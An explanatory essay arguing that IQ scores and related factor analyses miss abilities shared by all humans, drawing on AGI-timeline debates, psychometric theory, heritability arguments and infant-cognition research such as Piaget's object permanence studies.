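# Intelligence tests, the abilities all humans share, and what AI lacks

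## The claim that IQ differences hide what matters

An intelligence test compares people by giving them puzzles and questions that some answer better than others. The score, called the intelligence quotient or IQ, measures how well a person did relative to people of the same age. Psychologists have given such tests for more than a century. People now talk about artificial intelligence in similar terms, saying that a model is about as smart as an average adult or a bright student.

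Some writers object that focusing on IQ differences hides the abilities all humans share. Everyone who sits an IQ test knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, that a push makes things move and that other people have thoughts of their own. These abilities do not distinguish one test-taker from another, so the scores barely reflect them. They could still make up most of intelligence, and an AI might do well on the tests without them.

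The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, made this objection in early 2025, most likely in February, in a comment on his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. The essay argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn to handle as wide a range of problems as people can, is probably decades away because important ideas are still missing. He was replying to a commenter called Raemon, who had argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very smart people can handle more complexity at once, have better building blocks to combine, and search more efficiently for the useful ones. Raemon wrote that current models had "basically all the tools a moderately smart human have" for producing new ideas, but fell short in noticing when their own work was going badly and in sticking to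 a plan for a long time. Raemon expected a great deal of varied training to fix both problems.

"Differences between people are less directly revelative of what's important in human intelligence," Benson-Tilsen replied. He guessed that all or very nearly all children have "all or nearly all the intelligence juice", and that adults fail to appreciate how much a child does in constructing a world. By this he means something like an infant building up concepts of objects, space, causes and other minds from its own experience. A later debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, gives the example of a chair, which children learn to think about largely by themselves before they attach the word. The comparison with a moderately smart human baffled him. He felt like the subject of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which everyone else insists that the short line is the long one.

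The reply is only a few sentences long, and its main claim is a guess made without evidence. But it identifies a real gap in Raemon's reasoning. Even an accurate list of what distinguishes very smart people from average people leaves out the abilities both groups share, so a model could have everything on the list and still lack those abilities. This doesn't show that models do lack them, and Raemon could fairly answer that the evidence was the models' actual performance and that smart people were only an illustration. The models in question were from early 2025, nearly two years older than today's.

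### Scores that compare and scores that describe

Psychologists use the term "individual differences" for the ways people differ on a measured trait. A shared ability is one that nearly every healthy human acquires, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists.

IQ tests are norm-referenced, meaning that a score shows where someone stands relative to other people. Test makers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so someone who scores 115 has done better than about 84% of the comparison group. The score does not show which problems that person can solve. A criterion-referenced test, such as a driving test, measures what someone can do regardless of how others perform, so every candidate could pass on the same day.

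The g factor is a statistical summary of individual differences. Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, that marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The two sets of marks therefore shared about 45% of their variation (0.67 squared). Spearman also derived a single score from all the subjects, and it correlated with French at 0.88, more strongly than English did. This is what we would expect if each mark reflected one common dimension, g, plus influences specific to the subject. But if every pupil had identical marks, nobody could compute a correlation, and there would be no g, however much the pupils knew.

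AI developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of problems that a model gets right, so it resembles a driving test score more than an IQ.

### Pigeons, chimpanzees and two meanings of intelligence

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between g and intelligence with the example of a designer trying to build the first heavier-than-air flying machine. The designer should ask how birds stay up at all. It would be odd to start by measuring how well individual pigeons fly and looking for a central "Fly-Q" that predicts a pigeon's speed or turning radius better than any single measurement does. Such a factor might well exist and predict pigeon performance very well, but having wings would contribute nothing to it, because every pigeon in the sample has them.

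The analogy is weak in one respect, because variation can reveal a mechanism when the sample includes individuals in whom it fails. If a few pigeons had broken wings, the differences between birds would make the importance of wings obvious. Psychologists have likewise learned a lot from people with brain injuries or developmental disorders. So the analogy is an argument against relying on studies of ordinary variation among healthy people, which is what most IQ scores reflect, and not against learning from human differences in general. Benson-Tilsen's phrase "less directly" allows for this.

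Yudkowsky would rather compare humans with chimpanzees. *General intelligence* says that the two species share about 95% of their DNA and that human brains are only three times as large, yet humans can learn an enormous variety of things that evolution never prepared them for, from building dams to launching space probes. He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever accounts for that gap. He grants that g is some evidence for it, since without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either, but he thinks the comparison between species is much stronger evidence. However, that comparison misses any ability that humans and chimpanzees both have, for the same reason that IQ misses abilities common to all humans.

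Benson-Tilsen concludes from people's neglect of the abilities they all share that AI is further from human intelligence than it looks. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that this neglect makes people underestimate how much mental work different tasks have in common. Tasks as different as commanding a ship and working a forge may both depend on planning in nested steps and correcting one's movements in real time. A machine that can do one thing may therefore be closer than it seems to doing another, just as a system that drives blue cars is very close to driving red ones. He allows for exceptions, such as programs that learned to play superhuman Go without being able to do much else. Someone could therefore agree with both of them about IQ and still not know whether AGI is near.

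These two writers belong to the same online community, so their agreement about IQ counts for less than it might. Geoffrey Miller, who comes to the issue from evolutionary psychology, points out that psychologists use "intelligence" in at least two senses. In cognitive and evolutionary psychology, it can refer to universal abilities that humans share. In IQ research, it refers to individual differences in ability, and the g factor belongs to this second sense. Confusing the two leads people to imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900, a number Miller finds meaningless, or to assume that "general intelligence" in the IQ sense is an ability to achieve any goal in any domain.

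Miller and Yudkowsky disagree about what underlies the universal abilities. Yudkowsky believes that some set of improvements gave humans one very widely applicable capacity to learn. Miller thinks that treating general intelligence as a distinct mental faculty seriously misunderstands the research. If Miller is right, all humans share a collection of abilities, and an AI could have some of them and lack others. The objection to IQ doesn't require a single substance that a machine either has or lacks, although the phrase "intelligence juice" rather suggests one.

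Intelligence can be defined without comparing people. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. By this definition, even the gut bacterium *E. coli* is slightly intelligent, because it swims straight for longer when the glucose around it is increasing. Miller accepts the definition as close to the universal sense of the word. A population of exact clones could be highly intelligent in Russell's sense, even though there would be no differences between them for an IQ test to rank.

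### What a test takes for granted

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extends this argument from people to machines. Someone who gives a person an intelligence test assumes that the person has human intelligence and measures only how much. Whether a machine has intelligence at all is still an open question, and the test wasn't designed to answer it.

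At the start of the twentieth century, the Paris school system asked Alfred Binet for a way to identify pupils who would need extra help. Binet and his colleague Theodore Simon could not measure intelligence directly, so they looked for behaviour that goes along with it. Later tests did the same, and vocabulary became a common measure. Vocabulary indicates a child's intelligence because of how children learn words, but the link breaks easily even among humans. An English vocabulary test, for example, doesn't measure the intelligence of a child who grew up speaking Spanish. Roitblat thinks the link doesn't exist for a language model, an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text, because its designers determine what vocabulary and "experience" it gets. Practice also affects scores. According to the owner of the SAT, an American college admissions test, twenty hours of practice raise a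 student's score by 115 points, and a model's training text contains far more practice material than any student could get through in that time.

Roitblat adds a point of logic. "A generally intelligent system would pass this test; this system passed; therefore it is generally intelligent" is a fallacy, because there may be other ways to pass. This is correct, but it proves less than Roitblat wants. The same fallacy threatens every inference from a test score, including a child's, and scores can still be good evidence. How good depends on how often a system *without* the ability would pass. In the notation of probability, where A means that the system has the ability,

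$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine with the ability passes 90% of the time, and a machine without it passes 80% of the time because it has seen similar questions. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.125. If the questions are of a new kind and a machine without the ability would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 18. The value of a human intelligence test for machines therefore depends on how many other ways a machine has to reach the answer, and for a published test there are plenty. This is a safer claim than Roitblat's, which is that such tests are wholly inappropriate for machines.

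Benson-Tilsen had described the same failure in the original essay. When a person says certain sensible things about category theory, a branch of mathematics, a listener can infer that the person has a feel for the objects behind the words, and could recognise them in a new setting or say what would follow if one of their properties changed. *Views on when AGI comes* calls this a "broken inference" for language models. It argues that developers optimise models for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples, while the better signs of understanding take a long time to show and are hard to score. Benson-Tilsen later added a comparison with search engines. Someone who did not know how they work might marvel that a computer that once could not write a poem now produces one as good as Billy Collins's after a few keystrokes.

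The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which compose text that nobody has written before. But it does show that an unimpressive source can produce impressive output, so we have to know something about the source before giving credit for the output.

### Three claims in one

Benson-Tilsen's few sentences, together with the arguments that resemble them, run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

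1. The ranking claim: tests that rank people fail to reveal the abilities that practically all people share.
2. The machine-testing claim: when an AI takes such tests, or the benchmarks that developers use in their place, the results also fail to reveal whether it has those abilities.
3. The deficit claim: AI does in fact lack some of those abilities, and the lack matters.

The ranking claim does not imply the machine-testing claim. Suppose nobody can solve a puzzle without keeping track of an object as it passes behind another. All adults can do that, so differences in their scores must come from something else and don't measure the shared ability. But if a machine that has never seen anything like the puzzle solves it, the machine can track hidden objects. The puzzle is a good test for the machine because solving it requires an ability that the machine, unlike the adults, might not have.

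The machine-testing claim also does not imply the deficit claim. If exams cannot show whether an AI has a concept of a lasting object, the AI may still have one, and only another kind of evidence could settle the question. The deficit claim could also be true while the machine-testing claim is false. Ordinary benchmarks would then reveal the missing ability, and developers would know what to work on.

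The claim that this lack matters also needs its own argument. Aircraft fly faster than pigeons without flapping their wings. Yudkowsky raises the possibility of a mind that is general but weaker than a human one because it lacks the special equipment humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. Such a mind would lack several things that all healthy people have and would still be generally intelligent. Benson-Tilsen needs the missing ability to be more like lift, which flight requires, than like flapping. He thinks it is, because he believes people's power to understand unfamiliar things comes from making new concepts.

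The deficit claim also has to be testable, and it isn't if its defenders can attribute every AI success to some shortcut. In early 2025 another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pressed Benson-Tilsen on this, and Benson-Tilsen named three things he did not expect AI to do soon: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as their own, do insightful science unaided, and match the language models of the day with 300 times less training data. Only the last includes a number, and he immediately ruled out one way of meeting it, which was to train a small model on the internal activity of a large one. He objected that people constantly rely on judgements they could not turn into a bet, such as when a court infers what a defendant intended. Courts do rely on such judgements, but they have procedures for reaching a verdict when the parties disagree, and there is no agreed procedure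 for judging machine understanding.

He locates the ability in childhood, but none of his three examples has much to do with childhood. Raemon later asked what would show that an AI was as smart as a four-year-old. Benson-Tilsen found this hard to answer, because from the outside most of what a small child does looks like a series of easy tasks. He suggested learning from very few examples. Another suggestion in the same discussion was creating a creole. Children do this when they grow up hearing a pidgin, a makeshift second language that adults use among themselves, and turn it into a native language. If an AI did the same from the speech such children hear, without a library of existing languages, that would be strong evidence against the deficit claim.

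## How tests that rank people lose what people share

The ranking claim is the easiest of the three to check, because psychologists have documented in detail how they build and analyse their tests. They first choose which questions to keep, and later study how people's scores vary. Both stages tend to leave out abilities that everyone has.

### Choosing the questions

Psychologists call a single question or puzzle an item. Test makers usually try out more items than they need on a sample of people and calculate two figures for each. An item's difficulty, written $p$, is the proportion of people who get it right, so easier items have higher difficulty figures. An item's discrimination is how well it separates people who do well on the rest of the test from people who do badly.

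An item that nearly everyone passes can't separate people much. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The average score on the item is then $p$, and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If half the sample passes, the variance is 0.25, its maximum. If 99.9% pass, it is about 0.001, and if everyone passes, it is zero. The variance, $p(1-p)$, also limits the item's covariance with the total score, which equals the variance multiplied by the gap in average total score between people who pass the item and people who fail it. If the one person in a thousand who fails an easy item scores 50 points lower on the whole test, the covariance is about 0.05. An item that half the sample passes, and whose passers score 10 points higher, has a covariance of 2.5, which is fifty times as large.

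So test makers would usually drop a question about whether a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa once they had tried it out. Adults would all get it right, so it would take up time without helping to rank anyone. Test makers do keep some easy questions to tell the lowest scorers apart, and tests for young children start with much easier ones.

Item response theory, which many test makers now use, describes each item by a curve. The curve gives the chance $P$ that a person answers correctly, depending on the person's level $\theta$ of whatever the test measures:

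$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, now defined as the level at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. Levels are usually measured in standard deviations from the population average, so about 95% of people fall between −2 and 2. If the sofa question had a difficulty of −6 and a discrimination of 1.5, someone at −2 would have a 99.75% chance of answering correctly, and someone at 2 would have a 99.999% chance. The statistical information an answer provides about a person's level is $a^2P(1-P)$, which for the sofa question would be close to zero for practically every adult.

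The question itself is sound. Its curve rises steeply, but at a level of ability below that of any healthy adult. A baby, an animal or a machine might be at that level, provided the question relates to the ability in the same way for them as for healthy adults (a condition psychologists call measurement invariance).

Norming removes even more. The makers give the finished test to a large sample that resembles the population, and then convert each raw score $x$ using the sample's average $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

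$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x - m}{s}$$

If the average score on a test is 40 right answers and the standard deviation is 8, a person with 48 right answers has an IQ of 115. If the test makers add twenty questions that everyone answers correctly, the person's score rises to 68 and the average rises to 60, but the standard deviation is still 8 and the person's IQ is still 115.

This has happened with real improvements in performance. The philosopher Ned Block's *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996) describes a worldwide rise in IQ of about three points per decade. In the Netherlands, eighteen-year-olds' average score on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, rose by 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Researchers could see the rise because they compared generations on the same scale. Whenever test makers norm a test on a new sample, they reset the average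 to 100, so nobody could tell from the new IQs alone that performance had changed.

### Strong effects that rank people badly

Experimental psychologists mostly study how minds work in general, so they look for effects that appear in nearly everyone and treat differences between people as noise. Psychologists who build IQ tests look for those differences and set aside what people share. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, compare the two traditions to a picture in which figure and background have changed places. For years, many researchers assumed that a task that reliably produces an effect would also reliably measure differences between people.

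Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, checked this for seven well-known tasks. In one of them, the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. When many laboratories repeated a set of published experiments, the Stroop effect turned up in every attempt. Hedge and colleagues recruited three groups of students, 154 in all, and had each group do three or four of the tasks twice, three weeks apart. They then calculated how consistently each task ranked the students, using the intraclass correlation:

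$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance between sessions} + \text{error variance}}$$

A value of 0.8 or more counts as excellent by convention, 0.6 as good and 0.4 as moderate. The value for Stroop slowing was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. It was only 0.22 for the tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. It was zero for the tendency to take in a large letter before the small letters that compose it, although that effect was robust and about the same size in both sessions. For a questionnaire on impulsiveness designed to rank people, the values were between 0.70 and 0.91 with the same students.

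The low figures come from small differences between people, not from large measurement errors. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group, the measurement error was 15 milliseconds for how much the distracting arrows slowed a student, and 24 milliseconds for the student's plain speed on the easy trials. Yet ranking the students by plain speed gave more consistent results (0.74) than ranking them by how much they were slowed (0.40), because they differed much more in speed than in how much the arrows distracted them.

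Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that small differences between people reduce the spread of the results, which makes an average effect easier to detect but people harder to rank. However, ranking depends on the *ratio* of true differences to noise, while detecting an effect depends on their sum, so neither determines the other and a task could do well at both. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina and colleagues (2023) modified some decision-conflict tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information more fully, and got reliable differences between people in under a hundred trials. The paradox therefore tends to occur when researchers pick tasks for their strong average effects.

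It is also only indirect evidence about abilities like tracking a hidden object, since stumbling over the word "red" is a side effect of reading well. But it shows with real data that something can be present in practically everyone and very easy to detect, yet hardly show up in a ranking.

### Where a shared ability goes in the factor model

Some shared abilities get past the first stage because hard questions require them too. The puzzle described earlier, for example, requires tracking a hidden object. Such an ability contributes to every score on the test, so one might expect an analysis of the scores to find it.

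The usual analysis relies on a factor model, which splits each person's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{constant} + \text{loading} \times \text{trait} + \text{noise}$$

The trait is something people differ in, such as $g$. Statisticians usually measure it in standard deviations from the average, so an average person has a trait value of 0. The loading is how many points one standard deviation of the trait adds to a score on a particular test, and the constant is the average person's score. If an ability adds the same number of points to everyone's score, those points are part of the constant.

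Take two tests with loadings of 8 and 7, and let the noise in each have a standard deviation of 6. The variance of the first is $8^2 + 6^2 = 100$ and that of the second is $7^2 + 6^2 = 85$. The noise in one test has nothing to do with the noise in the other, so only the trait connects them, and their covariance is $8 \times 7 = 56$. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{56}{\sqrt{100 \times 85}} \approx 0.61$$

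This calculation doesn't use the constants. Suppose the average score on the first test is 100, and 40 of those points depend on the ability to keep track of objects. If everyone lost those 40 points, the average would fall to 60, but the correlation would still be 0.61, and a factor analyst would calculate the same $g$ from the new scores.

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) stresses that this kind of factor analysis uses only correlations, and calculating a correlation starts with subtracting the averages. Looking at the averages wouldn't help much, because an average of 100 could mean that everyone has a powerful ability or that the questions were easy, and we can't tell which from the scores.

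Now suppose that a small fraction $q$ of people lack the ability, that whether someone lacks it is unrelated to their level of the trait, and that lacking it lowers a person's score on the first test by 40 points. The ability then adds $40^2 \times q(1-q)$ to the variance.

| People who lack the ability | Variance it adds | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
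| 1 in 100 | 15.8 | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 144 | 59% |
| Half | 400 | 80% |

In every row, the ability is worth 40 points to each person who has it. Its share of the variance goes from nothing to four fifths only because the number of people without it changes. A researcher who found that an ability explained 1.6% of the variance might dismiss it as a minor influence. The correlation between the tests would not reveal the mistake, because it rises only from 0.607 to 0.614 if one person in a thousand lacks the ability and loses 40 points on both tests.

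### Fingers, earrings and scurvy

Geneticists face the same problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Block's example is the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes cause nearly everyone to grow five, but the heritability of the number is almost certainly very low, because most people with fewer than five fingers lost some in accidents or had their development disturbed before birth, for example by the drug thalidomide.

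The geneticist Richard Lewontin had made the general argument in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. Genes might account for little of the variation in a characteristic either because they have little effect on it or because everyone carries the same version of a gene that strongly affects it. An analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases. Lewontin thought that researchers had replaced one question with another almost without noticing. They wanted to know what causes a characteristic, but its causes were too entangled to separate. If one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each of them built. So researchers measured the causes of *differences* in the characteristic instead.

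Scurvy is another example. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) points out that people get scurvy because their diet lacks vitamin C and their bodies can't make any. Most mammals can make their own, but humans carry a mutation that disables one of the necessary enzymes. Since every human has the mutation, it doesn't explain why some people get scurvy and others don't. The heritability of scurvy is zero, even though people wouldn't get it without the mutation.

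Conversely, something can account for much of the variation between people without being a fundamental part of how they work. Block notes that when only women wore earrings, having an earring was highly heritable, because a chromosome accounted for most of the difference between people with and without one, even though no gene builds earrings. The same applies to $g$. It may well correspond to something important in the brain, but its share of the variance doesn't show that.

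### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Some researchers have made this mistake about $g$. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that $g$ is a mental mechanism that evolved to solve unfamiliar problems, such as how to cross a flooded river. Borsboom and Dolan replied in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006) that nobody had found evidence of such a mechanism. Psychologists had introduced $g$ only to explain why scores on different tests correlate.

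Borsboom and Dolan compare $g$ to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may well lead to differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician could still infer a hidden "birth weight factor" from the correlations among those outcomes, using the same mathematics that produces $g$. The factor would be real, but it would not be an organ or a process inside anyone. Similarly, if $g$ exists, each person has some level of it, just as each person has a height. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of $g$, also distinguished it from intelligence. He wrote that psychologists could in principle study intelligence in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did to discover laws of memory by experimenting on himself, but could never have discovered $g$ that way.

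By contrast, we can observe language learning in any healthy infant who grows up among speakers. Children differ a lot in how quickly they learn, just as some hearts work better than others. This complicates the worked example above, which treated a shared ability as something a person either has or lacks. An IQ test can detect differences in how *well* a shared ability works, and these are probably part of what it measures. But it doesn't measure the much larger contribution of having the ability at all.

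Heritability, like $g$, can be calculated only when people differ. If everyone had identical school marks, there would be no $g$. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) imagine an epidemic that leaves a single survivor. Height would then have no heritability, although the survivor would be as tall as before.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this point more formally in 2004. Patterns found by comparing many people at one moment will match the patterns within a single person over time only if the process is *ergodic*. For that, the same model must describe everyone's behaviour, and nobody's behaviour can show a trend over time. People learn, grow up and differ from one another, so psychologists can rarely count on either condition. Borsboom and Haslbeck give the example of typing. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they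 are more skilled, but anyone who forces themselves to type faster than usual will make more mistakes than they usually do.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argued that a hidden variable such as $g$ might cause differences in test scores without having a causal role in any one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any real cause must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credited the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind models with hidden variables are. If Weinberger is right, calling $g$ a cause is a claim about individual minds, which correlations between test scores do not establish.

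Comparisons between people can still show how individuals work. Borsboom and Haslbeck mention that most of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing smokers with non-smokers. This was possible because some people smoke and others don't. If every adult had always smoked the same amount, researchers could not have made this comparison, and lung cancer would have seemed to be due to chance.

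### One factor from thousands of abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that $g$ can also appear when no single general ability exists. If the mind has a great many separate abilities and each test draws on a large number of them, any two tests will have some abilities in common, which is enough to make their scores correlate. For example, if each score is the sum of 400 independent and equally variable abilities, and two tests share 200 of them, their correlation is 200/400, or 0.5.

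Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model. He gave each of 1,000 imaginary people random amounts of 2,766 abilities, all independent of one another. He then made up 11 tests, each of which added together between 232 and 882 of the abilities plus a little noise. Only three abilities counted toward every test. When Shalizi ran a standard factor analysis on the scores, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and a statistical test gave no evidence that a second factor was needed. Across a thousand repetitions with new random tests, a single factor described 29% of the variance on average. He estimates that $g$ typically describes about a third of the variance in real intelligence tests.

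A dominant factor is mathematically guaranteed whenever all the correlations are positive. Shalizi thinks psychologists also argue in a circle, because they accept a new intelligence test if it correlates well with existing ones, then cite the high correlations between tests as evidence for $g$.

Thomson's result proves less than Shalizi's title suggests. The simulated tests fit a single factor too well, whereas real test batteries need several, and Shalizi himself says that thousands of independent abilities are not a serious picture of thought. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which gives no evidence about the time but might happen to be right. So there may be one dominant cause of differences in test performance, but the correlations alone can't show it. They are therefore weaker support than they might seem for Yudkowsky's suggestion in *General intelligence* that $g$ is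 some evidence of a general capacity to learn.

The ranking claim doesn't depend on who is right about this. If all of Shalizi's imaginary people also had the same large amount of a 2,767th ability, and every test drew on it, all their scores would go up but the factor analysis would not change.

### When differences do reveal a shared ability

The memory researcher Benton Underwood thought the best use of individual differences was to reject bad theories about how everyone's mind works, and that psychologists were neglecting it. In a lecture published in 1975 as *Individual Differences as a Crucible in Theory Construction*, he gave an example from his own laboratory. He and his colleagues had proposed that everyone recognises a word they saw earlier by sensing how often they have encountered it. If this is true, people who are good at judging how often something has occurred must also be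 good at recognising words. Underwood said that a correlation of zero would have forced them to abandon the theory. The correlation was positive, but he regretted having run some fifty studies before checking it.

Underwood was careful about what a positive result means. Mental abilities usually correlate with one another anyway, so he treated it as permission to continue and nothing more. The zero result was supposed to be decisive, and here the reliability paradox causes trouble. If two measures are imperfect, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

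$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to an observed correlation of about 0.24. If people hardly differ in the process, the reliability approaches zero and so does the observed correlation, even when the process is essential and the theory is correct. Underwood required a process that researchers can measure reliably, which rules out the abilities that everyone has to the same degree. His method works for shared abilities that vary in efficiency, and there may be many of these.

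Sauce and Matzel think Underwood was too modest. An experiment can establish that cholesterol blocks arteries, they argue, but only the study of real populations can show how much cholesterol contributes to heart disease, or how much exercise offsets it. That is a good reason to study differences between people, but studying them doesn't help us find causes that never vary. Comparing people with one another would not reveal the mutation behind scurvy, because all humans share it, so we have to compare humans with mammals that make their own vitamin C.

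Children also reveal shared abilities, because they don't have them all yet. The scale that Binet and Simon published in 1908 grouped items by the age at which most children could pass them. One task for three-year-olds was to point to their nose, eyes and mouth. Practically every adult can do this, so the task would be useless in an adult test, but it distinguishes very well among small children. If 10% of two-year-olds, 50% of three-year-olds and 95% of four-year-olds could pass a task like this (the figures are invented), the variance in pass/fail scores for a group with equal numbers of each age would be about 0.25, the highest possible.

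A child's mental age was the age at which an average child did equally well. This measure still compared children with one another, but it rose as a child acquired abilities that everyone eventually acquires. Converting mental age to IQ removed that information. In 1912, the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and others later multiplied the result by 100, so a five-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 120. But an average five-year-old and an average ten-year-old both have an IQ of 100, even though the ten-year-old has learned much more. The modern formula gives the same result because it compares children only with others of their own age.

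The lost information can be recovered. Item response theory can place items for different ages on one scale, as long as neighbouring age groups answer some of the same items, and some modern tests report growth scores this way. The Woodcock–Johnson tests, for example, have a scale on which about 500 is the average for a ten-year-old, and a child's score rises as the child learns. So the claim about ranking is true of IQ but much less true of the tests from which psychologists calculate it. Growth scales, however, can measure only what children are still learning at the age when the items begin, and a child who can follow the instruction to point to their nose already knows a great deal about objects and people. Tests for infants start earlier.

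Injury and illness can also create variation where there was none. Block remarks that if half the population suffered brain damage that lowered their IQ, the causes of variation in IQ would be quite different. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man with severe epilepsy, known for decades only as H.M. Afterwards he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, which almost all humans can do. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. His IQ score did not reveal the loss, although a few minutes of conversation with an interruption would have.

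Studies of brain injuries have found many specific links between abilities. Factor analysis predicted none of them, according to the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, whom Shalizi cites. Developmental disorders are also informative. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often speak far better than they can copy a simple pattern of blocks, and Shalizi thinks an IQ score doesn't help much in understanding them.

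Such cases are the best evidence that differences between people can reveal what people share. But they cover only the abilities that a person can lose and still be examined by a psychologist, and an injury seldom removes just one ability. Studying an adult who has lost an ability also tells us little about how infants acquire it.

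## What infants learn about the world before they can speak

For about ninety years, developmental psychologists have studied how children come to know that the world contains lasting objects, places, causes and other people. They agree that nearly every healthy child knows a good deal about all of these before speaking in sentences, but disagree about where the knowledge comes from. When Benson-Tilsen talks about a child constructing a world, he implies that infants work this knowledge out from experience, but evolution may have supplied part of it.

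### Piaget and the hidden object

The idea of constructing a world goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In *The Construction Of Reality In The Child*, Piaget (1954) argued that infants start with no concept of an object and gradually build one over about a year and a half. He based this on his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, whom he watched closely and set small problems, writing down what they did.

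Piaget thought that the concepts of object, space, causality and time had to develop together. An object that still exists when out of sight must be somewhere, so lasting objects need a space that contains them. Lasting objects can act on one another, so the infant's own actions no longer seem to be the cause of everything. And if objects persist, events can be ordered in time. Without the concept of objects, Piaget wrote, the infant has only "a world of pictures" that come and go for no reason.

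In Piaget's theory, infants learn by using and adjusting patterns of action, such as sucking or grasping. They assimilate a new thing when they treat it like a familiar one, for example by sucking on it, and they accommodate when they change the action to suit the thing. At first, infants can't tell the effects of their own actions from the rest of the world. Piaget argued that as their actions become more varied and better coordinated, they come to see themselves as one object among others. He mentions a baby who can't turn a bottle round to reach the teat because he or she doesn't know the bottle has another side.

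At two months and 27 days, Jacqueline watched her mother leave and kept looking at the place where she had disappeared. This looks like a belief that her mother still existed. Piaget thought that Jacqueline was only continuing to do what she had been doing, which was looking in that direction. He wanted to see an infant search for something hidden, and he divided the development of searching into six stages. (The ages for the first four are the ones that textbooks usually give.)

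| Stage | Usual age | What the infant does when an object disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Birth to 4 months | Keeps looking or feeling where it was, but does not search |
| 3 | 4 to 8 months | Continues a movement already under way, such as a grasp |
| 4 | 8 to 12 months | Searches under a cover, but takes no account of a move to a second hiding place |
| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Keeps track of moves it sees, but not of moves it doesn't see |
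| 6 | From 16 to 18 months | Works out where the object could have gone |

### Why infants look in the wrong place

The mistake infants make in the fourth stage is called the A-not-B error. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes a common way of producing it. While the infant watches, an experimenter puts a toy into one of two lidded wells in a box, well A. After a moment, the experimenter pushes the box within reach, and the infant usually gets the toy out. After six rounds, the experimenter puts the toy into well B while the infant watches. Infants of about seven to ten months typically reach for A again, while older infants reach for B.

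Piaget took the error to mean that the infant does not yet think of the toy as a separate thing with its own location. If so, the length of the wait before the infant reaches shouldn't matter. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, describe an experiment by Paul Harris in which ten-month-olds made more errors after a five-second delay than after none. Adele Diamond concluded that infants must both remember where the toy is and resist repeating a successful reach, and that they can't yet do both for long. However, some infants reach for A even when the toy is in full view at B and they don't need to remember where it is.

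Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and their colleagues give the body a larger role in explaining the mistake. Each reach for A makes another reach for A more likely, and seeing the toy at B may not be enough to overcome the habit. In their experiments, published in 1999, standing infants up between the A and B trials made them much less likely to reach for A again. This is hard to explain if infants fail because they don't know what an object is.

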